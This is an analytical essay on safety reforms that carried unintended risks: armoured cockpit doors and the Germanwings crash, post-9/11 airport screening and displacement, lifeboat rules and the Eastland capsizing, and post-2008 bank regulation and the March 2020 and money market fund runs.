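Before the attacks, a strong person could force open a cockpit door, and keys were widely available. FAA rules also required that people be able to get in and out quickly in an emergency. When reformers proposed stronger doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee objected that even a vault would not help. He would open it, he said, "if they have a noose around my flight attendant's neck". The Commission agreed that a stronger door would have made little difference while crews still had orders to cooperate with hijackers.

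The reform therefore needed both a door that could withstand an attack and pilots who would keep it shut whatever hijackers did to the people in the cabin. After the attacks, airlines reversed the old instruction to cooperate with hijackers. Passengers on the fourth plane, United Airlines flight 93, had already reached the same conclusion that morning, when they learned what had happened to the other flights and tried to retake their own.

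The FAA knowingly accepted a safety risk to strengthen cockpit doors quickly. Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline* reports that the agency let airlines fit steel bars and locks from 9 October 2001, before anyone had settled how the altered doors would behave if a plane suddenly lost cabin pressure. Officials judged another attack to be the greater danger. In January 2002 the agency issued a permanent standard, *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), which required doors to resist forced entry, gunfire and shrapnel. Airlines had until 9 April 2003 to install doors that met it.

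Reinforced cockpit doors were a response to a single attack, but they protect against more than a repeat of it. They help against any attacker who comes from the cabin and needs the controls, whatever the attacker's weapon, motive or departure airport, and even if a screener made a mistake. They would also keep out a drunk passenger or a hijacker who wanted to go to Cuba.

### Bags, shoes and liquids

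In November 2001 Congress set deadlines for new security measures and created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the airlines. By the end of December 2002 the agency had more than 60,000 staff and was screening about 90% of checked bags for explosives, according to Dillingham, a witness before the 9/11 Commission.

The 9/11 hijackers did not put bombs in suitcases, and the Commission's staff considered baggage screening so remote from the attacks that they left it out of their account of what went wrong. Universal screening was a response to the Lockerbie bombing thirteen years earlier. Flynn calculated that airports needed well over 1,000 machines and that the budget a presidential commission recommended in 1997 would have bought about 50 a year, so installing them all would have taken at least twenty years. By mid-2000 only 101 machines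 were in use, at 37 airports. After 9/11, the TSA reached 90% coverage in little more than a year. The attacks made money available for an old, unfinished plan that had little to do with them.

Later rules followed later plots more closely.

| Measure | Plot it answered | What it still left open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing shoes at checkpoints | Attempted shoe bombing, December 2001 | Explosives elsewhere on the body |
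| Limits on liquids in hand luggage | Plan to use liquid explosives on transatlantic flights, 2006 | Explosives that are not liquid |
| Body scanners and full pat-downs | Attempted underwear bombing, December 2009 | Explosives inside the body |
| Ban on passengers carrying printer cartridges | Bombs hidden in printers sent as cargo, 2010 | Bombs in other electronic devices |

The ban on printer cartridges is the narrowest of these measures. The 2010 bombs travelled as cargo, but the ban applied to passengers. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which had sent the bombs, asked in its magazine whether the Americans thought it had no other way to hide explosives. Ben Brandt, a former threat analyst for an American airline, describes this in a 2011 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He adds that the group put the cost of its plot at $4,900, while the United States had spent some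 $56 billion on aviation security since 2001. The comparison is good propaganda, but it is misleading because most of that money was not a response to printer cartridges.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended a broader measure, telling the TSA and Congress to give priority to finding explosives on passengers themselves as well as in their bags. This covered shoes and underwear, and it came two years before the liquids plot and five years before the underwear bomb. Body scanners became a major part of screening only after the underwear bomb. They are the least narrow measure in the table because they can find objects almost anywhere under a passenger's clothes, but they are weak against bombs hidden inside the body.

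Brandt accuses the TSA of concentrating on particular methods of attack, such as hijackings and bombs carried by passengers, at the expense of others, such as corrupt employees and attacks on airports. His best example is Rajib Karim, a British Airways IT worker who corresponded with a senior figure in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch and wanted to become a flight attendant to carry out a suicide attack. Most airport staff who worked in secure areas entered them without being screened.

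Brandt wanted governments to admit that they could not protect every part of aviation, and to drop measures that cost a lot and reduced risk very little. The TSA was already testing a scheme that checked some travellers in advance and gave them a quicker search. It is hard to judge when to drop a rule, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented, and removing it reopens a route that attackers have already tried. The case for dropping a rule is strongest when a broader measure covers the same danger. A separate rule about shoes, for example, adds little if a scanner can reliably find explosives in them.

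### Displacement

Garvey describes an example of displacement from early 1995. After investigators found the plan to bomb airliners over the Pacific, the FAA ordered extra security measures for flights in the region. Over the next six weeks, American officials watched the plotters change targets because the new measures were too difficult to get past, and one man turned back from an air cargo building when he saw them in place.

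Economists had been looking for the same behaviour in statistics. In 1978 William Landes found that hijackings in the United States fell sharply after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler asked what the would-be hijackers did next. Terrorist groups have limited money and people, Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, so when one kind of attack takes more of either, they should turn to similar kinds, much as a business would.

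In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of each type of attack shifted when each of six policies began. Their model predicts the number of each type from the recent numbers of every type, so it can pick up links between, say, hijackings and kidnappings. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased.

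With this method, anything else that changed at about the same time as the policy can look like an effect of it. The finding that metal detectors reduced hijackings is better supported than the finding of displacement. *Testing a rational choice model* used a different technique, which estimates how the risk of a new hijacking attempt changes over time, and also concluded that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made attempts less likely. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review accepts the fall in hijackings but describes displacement only as something that may have happened. The reviewers found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

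After 9/11 the worry was that terrorists would switch from attacking aircraft to attacking trains. In March 2004 bombers killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid. That July the 9/11 Commission complained that over 90% of the TSA's annual $5.3 billion went to aviation, "to fight the last war". It warned that attackers had at least as much opportunity to do harm on railways and at sea as in aviation, and that railways and city transit were so open that they were hard to protect. A year later four bombers killed 52 people on three London Underground trains and a bus.

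The bombings show that the Commission was right about where people were vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence of displacement, which would mean that the bombers had wanted to attack planes but gave up because of the new defences. Trains were easy targets before 2001 too, and al-Qaeda and its allies kept plotting against aircraft, in 2006, 2009 and 2010. The case for displacement is stronger for attacks on airports themselves. Brandt saw a trend towards such attacks, including a suicide bombing at Moscow's Domodedovo airport and a shooting at Frankfurt airport, both in 2011, and thought that tighter screening was one likely cause. Security checks also create queues, which attackers can reach without being screened.

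A bomb on a train kills fewer people than an airliner flown into a skyscraper, so a policy that pushed attackers from planes to trains could still save lives. But an aviation regulator has little reason to count the deaths on trains. Financial regulators similarly overlook risks that firms move to places with weaker rules.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 flight 9525 of Germanwings, a low-cost airline owned by Lufthansa, left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had a history of severe depression, and the previous December he had begun to show symptoms of what may have been a psychotic episode. *Germanwings crash* (Euronews, 2016) reports that two weeks before the flight a private doctor had recommended that he enter a psychiatric hospital.

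According to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later Lubitz set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, far below the Alpine peaks ahead. At 9:33:47 an air traffic controller asked what altitude the flight was cleared for, and Lubitz did not answer. At 9:34:31 the captain, or someone with him, pressed the buzzer to request entry. Half a minute later Lubitz increased the plane's speed again. At 9:35:32 someone began knocking on the door and continued for three and a half minutes. The plane hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone on board.

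Lubitz had planned the crash. The BEA found that he had practised the same autopilot settings on the previous flight, when he was alone in the cockpit.

The electronic lock worked as its designers intended. The crew must be able to get in if the pilots collapse, but the pilots must be able to keep out a hijacker who has forced a flight attendant to give up the keypad code. The designers therefore let the person in the cockpit decide. Euronews (2015) explained two days after the crash that someone at the keypad outside could get in unless the person inside refused. Colleagues could therefore reach an unconscious pilot, but Lubitz was awake and kept the door locked.

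This arrangement assumes that whoever is in the cockpit can be trusted. The assumption comes from 9/11, when the danger was in the cabin. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* concluded that the security requirements had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the plane hit the ground. The reform did not cause Lubitz's illness or his decision, but it created part of the hazard, because the captain and crew might have forced open an older door.

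In January 2002, regulators would have needed a deliberate effort to imagine a pilot using the lock against his own captain, though the general danger from insiders was on record. They did consider side effects, such as problems with cabin pressure, and the 1987 crash had already taught them that an airline's own staff could bring down a plane. But the man in that case came from outside the cockpit, and a stronger door might have stopped him. In 2004 the Commission urged the TSA to plan for "the use of insiders", but it had terrorists in mind. A sensible design review might have covered the possibility that the wrong person was inside the cockpit.

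Some airlines already used a partial remedy, in which a flight attendant took the place of any pilot who left the cockpit, so that nobody was alone at the controls. Lufthansa did not require this. A second person might have opened the door for the captain, or made Lubitz less willing to try. But the rule regularly puts another member of staff in the cockpit, and Karim had wanted to become a flight attendant in order to destroy a plane. A regulator would have to judge whether murderous pilots or murderous cabin crew are the greater danger, with very few cases of either as evidence.

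French investigators did not recommend changing the doors. They accepted that the door had contributed to the crash but still thought an attack from outside the cockpit was the greater risk, FlightGlobal reports. Their eleven recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality. Doctors had known about Lubitz's illness but had not told the aviation authorities, partly because the confidentiality rules were unclear, and he had hidden it because he feared losing his licence, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. These recommendations were a sounder response than weakening the lock, because the system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between medical examinations.

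### Were the doors worth it?

Defenders of the doors make two claims, that no attack on the 9/11 pattern has succeeded since 2001 and that the doors were cheap.

The first claim is true, but a quiet period is weak evidence, as officials who trusted screening before 2001 learned. Other things changed too. Passengers now expect hijackers to kill them and would probably fight, intelligence agencies watch al-Qaeda more closely, and screeners search people as well as bags. The intention to repeat the attack lasted for a while. Brandt lists a 2002 plot to hijack an airliner and crash it into Singapore's Changi airport, but the plotters never reached a cockpit, so the plot did not test the doors.

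The claim about cost is stronger. The FAA had estimated $12,000 to $17,000 for each door, according to Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates*, and the estimate was much too low. By April 2003, FlightGlobal reported, airlines had paid $26,000 to $40,000 a door for Boeing planes and $23,000 to $55,000 per aircraft for Airbus ones. About 5,800 American planes had the new doors. Even at the highest price, the American total would be:

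- 5,800 × $55,000 = $319 million

The TSA was spending at least $4.7 billion a year on aviation, so fitting the whole fleet cost under 7% of one year's budget. This excludes the costs of maintenance and extra weight, which would have to be very large to make the total a major share of that budget.

The armoured cockpit doors were probably worth having, even allowing for the Germanwings crash of 2015. That crash killed 150 people, while the four planes hijacked in 2001 killed close to 3,000, or about 750 each. Preventing one such hijacking would save about as many lives as five crashes like Germanwings would take. Nobody knows how many attacks the doors have prevented, and it may be none. Still, attackers read about defences, and a plan to break through an armoured door while passengers fight back is unlikely to succeed.

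Most of the checkpoint rules are harder to defend in this way. The CrimeSolutions website, run by the US Department of Justice, rates metal detectors and airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but that rating does not cover the later rules on shoes, liquids or printer cartridges.

### Emergency planning and Hurricane Katrina

The reforms after 9/11 also changed how the United States prepared for disasters unrelated to terrorism. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 combined 22 federal agencies into a new department. One of them was the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which deals with floods and hurricanes.

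The new department spread its grants widely. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission objected that much of the money went to states by fixed shares or by population. It wanted officials to allocate grants strictly by risk, with Washington and New York at the top. President George W. Bush had already asked for a list of disaster scenarios, partly to answer the complaint that his administration spread its money too thinly. The draft list, called the National Planning Scenarios, became public by accident in March 2005 after more than three months on Hawaii's state website, according to the SourceWatch wiki page of the same name.

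Concentrating money on the greatest risks is good advice, but it makes the choice of risks matter more. A government that gives every state a little wastes some of the money but leaves each state with something to use in a flood. A ranking of places by how likely terrorists are to attack them does not show where a hurricane will do the most damage.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes 90,000 square miles of destruction, more than 1,500 deaths and tens of thousands of people without basic essentials for almost a week. It was easy to conclude that the government had neglected storms because it was focused on terrorism.

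Officials had planned for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. The U.S. House of Representatives' *A Failure of Initiative* has a whole chapter on Hurricane Pam, an exercise in which officials planned for a catastrophic hurricane hitting New Orleans. The scenario was close to the real event, unlike the one in the British influenza exercise. Planning for the wrong disaster therefore cannot explain the whole failure, and probably does not explain the largest part of it.

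The GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that federal, state and private organisations had sent substantial numbers of people and supplies, but not enough. Better preparation for terrorism should have reduced some of the shortage, since evacuation, shelter, medical care and working radios are useful after a bombing as well as a flood. If the country lacked them in 2005, it was not well prepared for a large terrorist attack either.

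## Lifeboats after the Titanic and the capsizing of the Eastland

The Titanic struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank in under three hours. It had about 2,200 people on board and lifeboat seats for 1,178, and more than 1,500 died. Officials and the public concluded that a ship should carry a lifeboat seat for every person aboard.

Three years after the Titanic sank, the steamer Eastland rolled over beside a Chicago dock and more than 800 people died. The transport historian George Hilton, in *Eastland* (1995), blamed alterations to the ship and the weight of the lifeboats and rafts its owners had just added. If he is right, the lifeboats were a more direct hazard than the cockpit door in the Germanwings crash, because they helped capsize the ship without anyone misusing them.

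### A lifeboat seat for everyone

Before the Titanic sank, American inspectors worked out how many lifeboats a passenger ship needed from its gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. An owner could therefore legally fill a ship with people and leave it short of boats. In April 1912 the head of the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger ships, told inspectors to go by the number of passengers instead. According to *Remembering the Eastland*, by the retired Coast Guard captain Christensen (2015), inspectors cut that ship's limit from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season because it had too few boats and rafts. An owner who wanted to carry more people now had to add boats and rafts.

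Thirteen countries, including Britain and the United States, then signed the Safety of Life at Sea treaty (SOLAS) in January 1914. They agreed that ships should carry enough lifeboats for every passenger and crew member and that everyone aboard should learn to use them, according to Today in History's *July 24, 1915 A Curbside Shipwreck* (2018).

In the United States, Senator Robert La Follette included a lifeboat requirement in his Seamen's Act, a law on sailors' rights and safety at sea. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, the Act required lifeboats for 75% of a ship's passengers. President Woodrow Wilson signed it in March 1915, and it was due to take effect that November.

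Shipowners on the Great Lakes had objected. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz of the Detroit and Cleveland Navigation Company told a Senate committee that the extra weight would make ships top-heavy and would probably capsize one. He was right about how the weight would affect stability, but he also had a commercial reason to oppose an expensive law, and senators may have discounted his warning because of it.

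### The Eastland's record

The Eastland was the first passenger ship from a Michigan yard that usually built freighters. It had to be fast and float high enough to enter shallow harbours. Christensen writes that the yard apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a passenger deck after calculating the ship's stability. Nobody tested the result. To steady the ship, the crew let water into ten ballast tanks in the bottom of the hull, five on each side. The tanks had no gauges, so engineers estimated the amount of water from how long the pumps had been running. They could not pump water from one side to the other.

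In July 1904 the Eastland nearly capsized with 3,000 people aboard, and in 1906 it leaned heavily with 2,530. Its reputation became so bad that an earlier owner advertised a reward in newspapers for anyone who could prove it unseaworthy, which nobody claimed. Hilton compared the ship to a bicycle because it was unsteady while people got on and off but stable once moving. Inspectors kept certifying it because they judged it by how it behaved under way.

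A new company bought the ship in 1914. One of the company's officials later testified that he knew little about the ship except that it was a bargain, and added, "All I do is sign blank checks." In the spring of 1915 the owners had concrete laid over rotting wooden decks. In early July they added three lifeboats and six rafts to the hurricane deck, at the top of the ship. An inspector, Robert Reid, then raised the ship's limit to 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. Nobody calculated how these changes affected the ship's stability.

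Marine Review (1915), a shipping magazine, estimated that the 2,572 people aboard on the day of the disaster weighed 193 tons, or 150 pounds each, which gives a sense of scale for the other loads.

| Load | Approximate weight (tons) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeboats and rafts added in July 1915 | 10 to 14 | Hurricane deck |
| Life jackets for 2,570 people | 8 | Mostly upper decks |
| Concrete laid in spring 1915 | 30 to 60 | Two lower decks |
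| 500 more passengers than in 1913 | 37.5 | Throughout the ship |
| Everyone aboard | 193 | Throughout the ship |

### Why weight high on a ship makes it tip

A ship's weight acts downward through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upward through the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship leans, more of the hull on the low side goes under, so the upward push moves towards that side. If the centre of gravity is low enough, the push turns the ship upright again.

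Naval architects measure this margin as the metacentric height. If a ship leans slightly, a vertical line drawn up from the centre of the underwater hull crosses the ship's own centreline at a point called the metacentre. The metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to that point. For small angles:

- righting moment (the turning force that brings the ship back) = weight of the ship × metacentric height × sine of the angle of lean

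A load placed high on the ship raises the centre of gravity and shortens that distance. If the distance falls to nothing, an upright ship no longer returns after a small push. Suppose that an imaginary steamer weighs 2,000 tons and its owner puts 12 tons of boats 25 feet above its centre of gravity:

- rise in the centre of gravity = (12 × 25) ÷ 2,012 = 0.149 feet, or about 1.8 inches

This would hardly matter on a ship with a metacentric height of three feet, since it would reduce that height by 5%. Hilton thought two to four feet was normal for a fully loaded ship like the Eastland. Smithsonian magazine reports that by July 1915, changes to the Eastland had cut its metacentric height to four inches. That figure must be a later reconstruction, since nobody measured the ship's metacentric height before the disaster.

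If the imaginary steamer also had only four inches of margin left, removing the boats would raise that to just under six. The boats would have reduced its margin by almost a third, but even without them it would have had less than a quarter of the two feet that Hilton considered the minimum.

### The morning of 24 July 1915

The Western Electric Company had chartered five ships to take its workers and their families to a picnic across Lake Michigan. The Eastland was the first to load. Passengers boarded at about 50 a minute while two federal inspectors counted them.

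The Eastland leaned first towards the dock and then away from it. The chief engineer, Joseph Erickson, tried to correct the lean by letting water into tanks on the high side. Twice in 20 minutes the ship recovered from leans of 10 to 15 degrees. The third time it kept going, and at about 30 degrees water came in through hatches and open portholes. At 7:28 it reached 45 degrees. Within two minutes it was lying on its side in 20 feet of water, still tied to the dock, and nobody had had time to launch a lifeboat.

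Christensen counts 844 dead, 841 of them passengers and three crew. Twenty-two families died together. Other totals differ slightly. US Deadly Events' *Crowded SS Steamer Eastland rolls-over at dock, Chicago, IL* compares published figures and gives a range of 812 to 844.

### Did the lifeboats sink the ship?

Some retellings go further than Hilton. In *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?*, Lochbaum thinks the ship very probably would not have capsized without the Titanic disaster, because its owners added lifeboats to comply with SOLAS and gave everyone aboard a place in one. He uses the ship's name for safety measures that reduce safety, and finds two examples in the emergency cooling systems of nuclear reactors.

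SOLAS, an agreement between countries, did not apply to the Eastland's day trip from Illinois to Indiana, and the Seamen's Act would not take effect for another three months. Christensen explains that the owners acted ahead of the Act because they feared it would reduce the number of passengers they could carry. Under the 1912 rule already in force, more boats and rafts meant more passengers. The Eastland's 11 lifeboats and 37 rafts had places for only 776 people, or 30% of the 2,570 it could carry.

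So the owners were adding boats in order to carry more passengers, and the 1912 rule probably added more weight in people than in boats. The 500 extra passengers weighed about three times as much as the boats and rafts added in July, though the passengers did not all stand on the top deck. Marine Review reported that competent authorities doubted the number of passengers had much to do with the accident, because 193 tons of people would not seriously tilt a ship of that size if it had enough stability of its own, which the Eastland lacked.

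The courts blamed the crew. In *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Erickson had negligently mishandled the ballast tanks and that the ship was seaworthy "if properly handled". There was good evidence for this. Marine Review believed the tanks were empty or nearly so when the ship capsized, and the same issue reported Erickson's statement that he had used only two of the five tanks on each side because he "thought two were enough". Frank Dority, who commanded the ship from 1903 to 1906, testified that it was unsteady only when the crew mishandled its ballast. Niles Nelson, an inspector, recalled that nearly all of the more than 2,300 newsboys aboard on a 1907 trip climbed to the top deck, and he concluded that it was a good boat.

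Dority and Nelson had both vouched for the ship in their work, so they had reputations to protect. The 1935 case was also a poor test of what caused the accident. The owners could limit what they paid to the value of the ship only if the fault had occurred without their knowledge, so a finding against an engineer suited them. The court-appointed commissioner who made that finding took evidence at least twelve years after the disaster, and Erickson died before the litigation ended. The appeals judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the commissioner. Hilton regarded Erickson as a convenient scapegoat.

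Federal prosecutors charged company officers, inspectors, the captain and Erickson, according to the National Archives' *Steamship Eastland Disaster*, but no court punished any of them.

Hilton and the courts disagree less than they seem to, because empty tanks at the bottom of a ship and heavy boats at the top both raise its centre of gravity. Erickson's mistakes and the owners' additions therefore reduced the same margin of stability, which was only a few inches. In 1906 the ship had leaned badly with almost as many people aboard as in 1915, and it recovered. Owners then took weight off the top by removing cabins and shortening the funnels, but in 1915 the new owners put weight back with boats, rafts and concrete. The lifeboats and rafts probably helped to capsize the ship, but they were a smaller cause than its design, and a better-ballasted Eastland might have survived them.

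### The missing stability test

The inspection service knew of the danger when the lifeboat rule began. In the same April 1912 circular, the head of the service warned inspectors that he would hold them personally responsible for any accident related to a ship's stability. But Reid and his colleagues testified that the law did not permit them to examine stability. Nelson told the commerce secretary, William Redfield, that his office could not have calculated a ship's metacentric height even if the government had ordered it to. He said people had suggested adding this to the inspectors' duties, and that he agreed.

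Congress could have rejected Schantz's advice without risking top-heavy ships by requiring a stability test whenever an owner added boats or passengers. Chicago ordered tests of large passenger steamers within two weeks of the disaster. In the first test, crews loaded 7,500 sandbags, weighing 375 tons in total, onto the upper decks of the steamer Christopher Columbus and moved them all to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees, and the experts aboard were satisfied.

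The federal government moved more slowly. Redfield's department ran the inspection service, and The Sunday Oregonian's *Redfield Fails to Fix Disaster Cause* (1916) accused him of whitewashing its part in the disaster and dropping the inquiry. In 1917 Congress gave senior inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers. The Eastland inquiry board had also recommended that naval architects approve every large steamer's plans and any later alterations, but this took much longer to become law. That reform was broad because it covered any alteration that could affect a ship's stability, whether the owner added lifeboats, concrete or another deck.

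### The radio watch and the ice patrol

Lifeboats work best in an accident like the Titanic's, in which the ship sinks slowly and stays level enough for the crew to fill and lower them. They are much less useful on a ship that rolls over. The liner Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed eleven weeks before the Eastland disaster, sank in about 18 minutes and leaned so far that the crew could launch few of its boats.

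Reformers also drew another lesson from the Titanic. The Californian was closer to it than the ship that picked up the survivors, but its only radio operator had gone to bed. The remedy was a continuous radio watch for distress calls. This helps in a fire, a collision, a storm or an engine failure, because the crew can report what has gone wrong and the rescuers need not have predicted it. It costs an owner the wages of extra operators and adds almost no weight. It would not have helped the Eastland, which capsized 20 feet from a dock in front of thousands of people.

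The ice patrol, which tracks icebergs in the North Atlantic and warns ships about them, is a narrow reform. It does not help against fire or a badly loaded ship. But icebergs drift towards the same shipping routes every year, so the next danger closely resembles the last one. The patrol also adds no weight to the ships it protects. It can prevent a collision, while a lifeboat is useful only after one.

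## Bank rules after 2008 and the crises that followed

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks fund themselves with more of their owners' money, keep more assets that they could quickly turn into cash, and pass a yearly test of whether they could survive a hypothetical recession. Critics object that these reforms neglected the rest of the financial system, and the trouble in March 2020 and the 2022 crisis among British pension funds did come mostly from outside the banks. The reforms also left a gap inside the banks, as became clear in March 2023 when depositors tried to take most of their money out of Silicon Valley Bank within two days.

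### What failed in 2008

Before the crisis, large financial companies had bought securities backed by American mortgages, mostly with borrowed money. Lenders could call much of that money back within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar its owners had put in, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owners' investment. When house prices dropped, lenders could not tell which companies had the worst losses, and they stopped renewing their loans. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008.

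Several of the companies at the centre of the 2008 crisis were not ordinary banks. Lehman did not depend on household savings. AIG, an insurer, had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not meet its obligations, so the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman failed. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, which takes cash from savers and companies, lends it out for short periods and lets them withdraw on any day, usually at exactly a dollar a share. It held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and on the day of the AIG loan it announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Investors took some $300 billion out of similar funds within a week, and the run eased only after the Treasury guaranteed the funds.

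The 2008 crisis showed that a run could start outside the banks. Reformers recognized this but put most of their effort into banks.

### Capital, cash and an imaginary recession

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. Before the crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, required common equity (the owners' stake) of only 2% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. After the crisis it raised this to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%, with more for the largest banks.

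Capital does not help a bank that cannot find cash today, so the committee also introduced the liquidity coverage ratio:

- liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress

The liquidity coverage ratio, which is a bank's high-quality liquid assets divided by its expected net cash outflows over 30 days, must be at least 100%. High-quality liquid assets are cash and things a bank can sell quickly, chiefly government bonds. Regulators set the expected outflows by assuming that a fixed share of each kind of deposit leaves. A bank that expects $10 billion to go out and $2 billion to come in during the 30 days needs $8 billion of liquid assets.

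The Federal Reserve began stress testing banks in 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the tests every year. Officials write a scenario for a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses in it and use the results to set how much capital the bank must hold.

These reforms addressed what had gone wrong in 2008, and some evidence suggests they worked. When Covid-19 hit the markets in 2020, banks were able to "absorb rather than amplify" the shock, according to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *FSB Report Warns of Systemic Risks in Nonbank Financial Sector*, 2020). But governments were also paying wages and supporting companies that year, which spared banks many loan losses, so the reforms passed a milder test than the headlines of 2020 suggest.

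### What became of the power over nonbanks

Congress tried to move the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms a rule covers and those it does not. The Dodd-Frank Act let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, place a large nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress might threaten the whole financial system. The council used this power on AIG, the lender GE Capital and the insurer Prudential Financial in 2013, and on the insurer MetLife in 2014.

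Five years later no company remained under this supervision. GE Capital sold most of its lending business, and the council released it in 2016. That year a federal judge cancelled MetLife's designation, partly because the council had not weighed the costs, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made designating a single company a last resort. It reversed much of that guidance in 2023 but had designated no new company by the end of 2024.

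The council's power to designate companies had some value, since GE Capital shrank at least partly to escape it. But keeping the power would not have prevented the next crisis. The council designates one company at a time, which suits a disaster caused by a single firm like AIG. In March 2020 the problem was that thousands of investors, few of them individually important, all wanted cash in the same fortnight.

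### The rush for cash in March 2020

Investors frightened by Covid-19 first bought American government bonds, called Treasury bonds, as investors usually do in a crisis. A bond's yield (the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price) falls as its price rises, and the ten-year yield fell to 0.54% on 9 March. Investors then began selling Treasury bonds too, because they wanted dollars and were selling whatever they thought they could. By 18 March the ten-year yield had more than doubled, to 1.18%, while share prices were still collapsing.

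Foreign holders, including central banks that needed dollars at home, sold about $300 billion of Treasury bonds during the month. Mutual funds sold bonds to repay their own investors. Hedge funds, private funds that often borrow heavily, had to unwind a position known as the basis trade, which works like this:

1. A fund buys $100 million of Treasury bonds and sells futures, contracts to deliver the same bonds in three months at a slightly higher price. Suppose the gap is worth $100,000 after costs.
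2. The fund borrows $98 million against the bonds, usually overnight, and puts in $2 million of its own. The $100,000 is then a 5% return in three months on an almost riskless trade.
3. In a panic, the futures price rises 1% while the price of the bonds does not. The fund will get this money back on delivery, but it must pay $1 million in cash now, half of all it put in. Its lenders may also ask for more security.
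4. If the fund cannot pay, it sells the bonds. That pushes their price down, widens the gap and brings the same demand to every other fund in the trade.

The hedge funds' share of the damage, compared with that of foreign holders and mutual funds, is still disputed. All three groups were selling to the same dealers, mostly parts of large banks, and the dealers ran out of capacity to buy more.

Two reforms adopted after 2008 may have made this worse. The first was a leverage ratio that counts a bank's total assets regardless of risk, so a dealer needs as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a doubtful loan of the same size. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve excluded Treasury bonds from the calculation for a year, which suggests that officials thought the rule was limiting dealers' ability to trade them, though sales on this scale would have strained dealers under any rule. The second reform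 sent more derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect cash from whoever is losing. This protects other firms if one like Lehman fails, but it also means that a price swing leads to an immediate demand for cash. Clearing houses stayed sound in March 2020, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020), but some of their demands may have been larger than expected.

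The Federal Reserve ended the rush by buying bonds. On 15 March it announced purchases of at least $500 billion of Treasury bonds and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. That was not enough, so on 23 March it removed the limit and began buying $75 billion of Treasury bonds a day. Its holdings grew by roughly $800 billion in the three weeks to 1 April.

### Money market funds run again

Money market funds are the strongest counterexample to the claim that reformers ignored nonbanks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, reformed them in both 2010 and 2014. The 2010 rules required funds to keep at least 30% of their assets in a form they could turn into cash within a week. The 2014 rules added measures for prime funds, which lend to companies and banks as well as to the government. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, its board could charge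 a fee for withdrawals or temporarily block them (known as putting up a gate). These measures were meant to stop a run like the one in 2008.

At the end of 2019, American money market funds held $4.3 trillion, of which about $1.2 trillion (28%) was in prime funds, according to *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022), an article in a journal of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of their money from the prime funds sold to institutions.

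The rule gave investors a reason to hurry. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $35 million is liquid. Investors withdraw $8 million, and the fund pays from its liquid assets. That leaves $27 million liquid out of $92 million, or 29.3%, which is low enough for the board to put up a gate. The fund could still pay out more than three times what investors have just taken. But an investor who expects others to withdraw $8 million does best to leave first, and if everyone reasons this way, the withdrawals come early.

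Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, looked for this effect in the outflows from prime funds. If the gates mattered, money should have left fastest from funds whose liquid assets were closest to the 30% line, and they concluded that the gates and fees did worsen the run. Because funds near the line might also have been weaker in other ways, they compared 2020 with the runs of 2008 and 2011, before the gates existed, according to the summary reported by Crane Data, which covers the funds. In that summary they wrote cautiously that the restrictions "might have exacerbated" the run, which is about as much as three runs with different causes can support.

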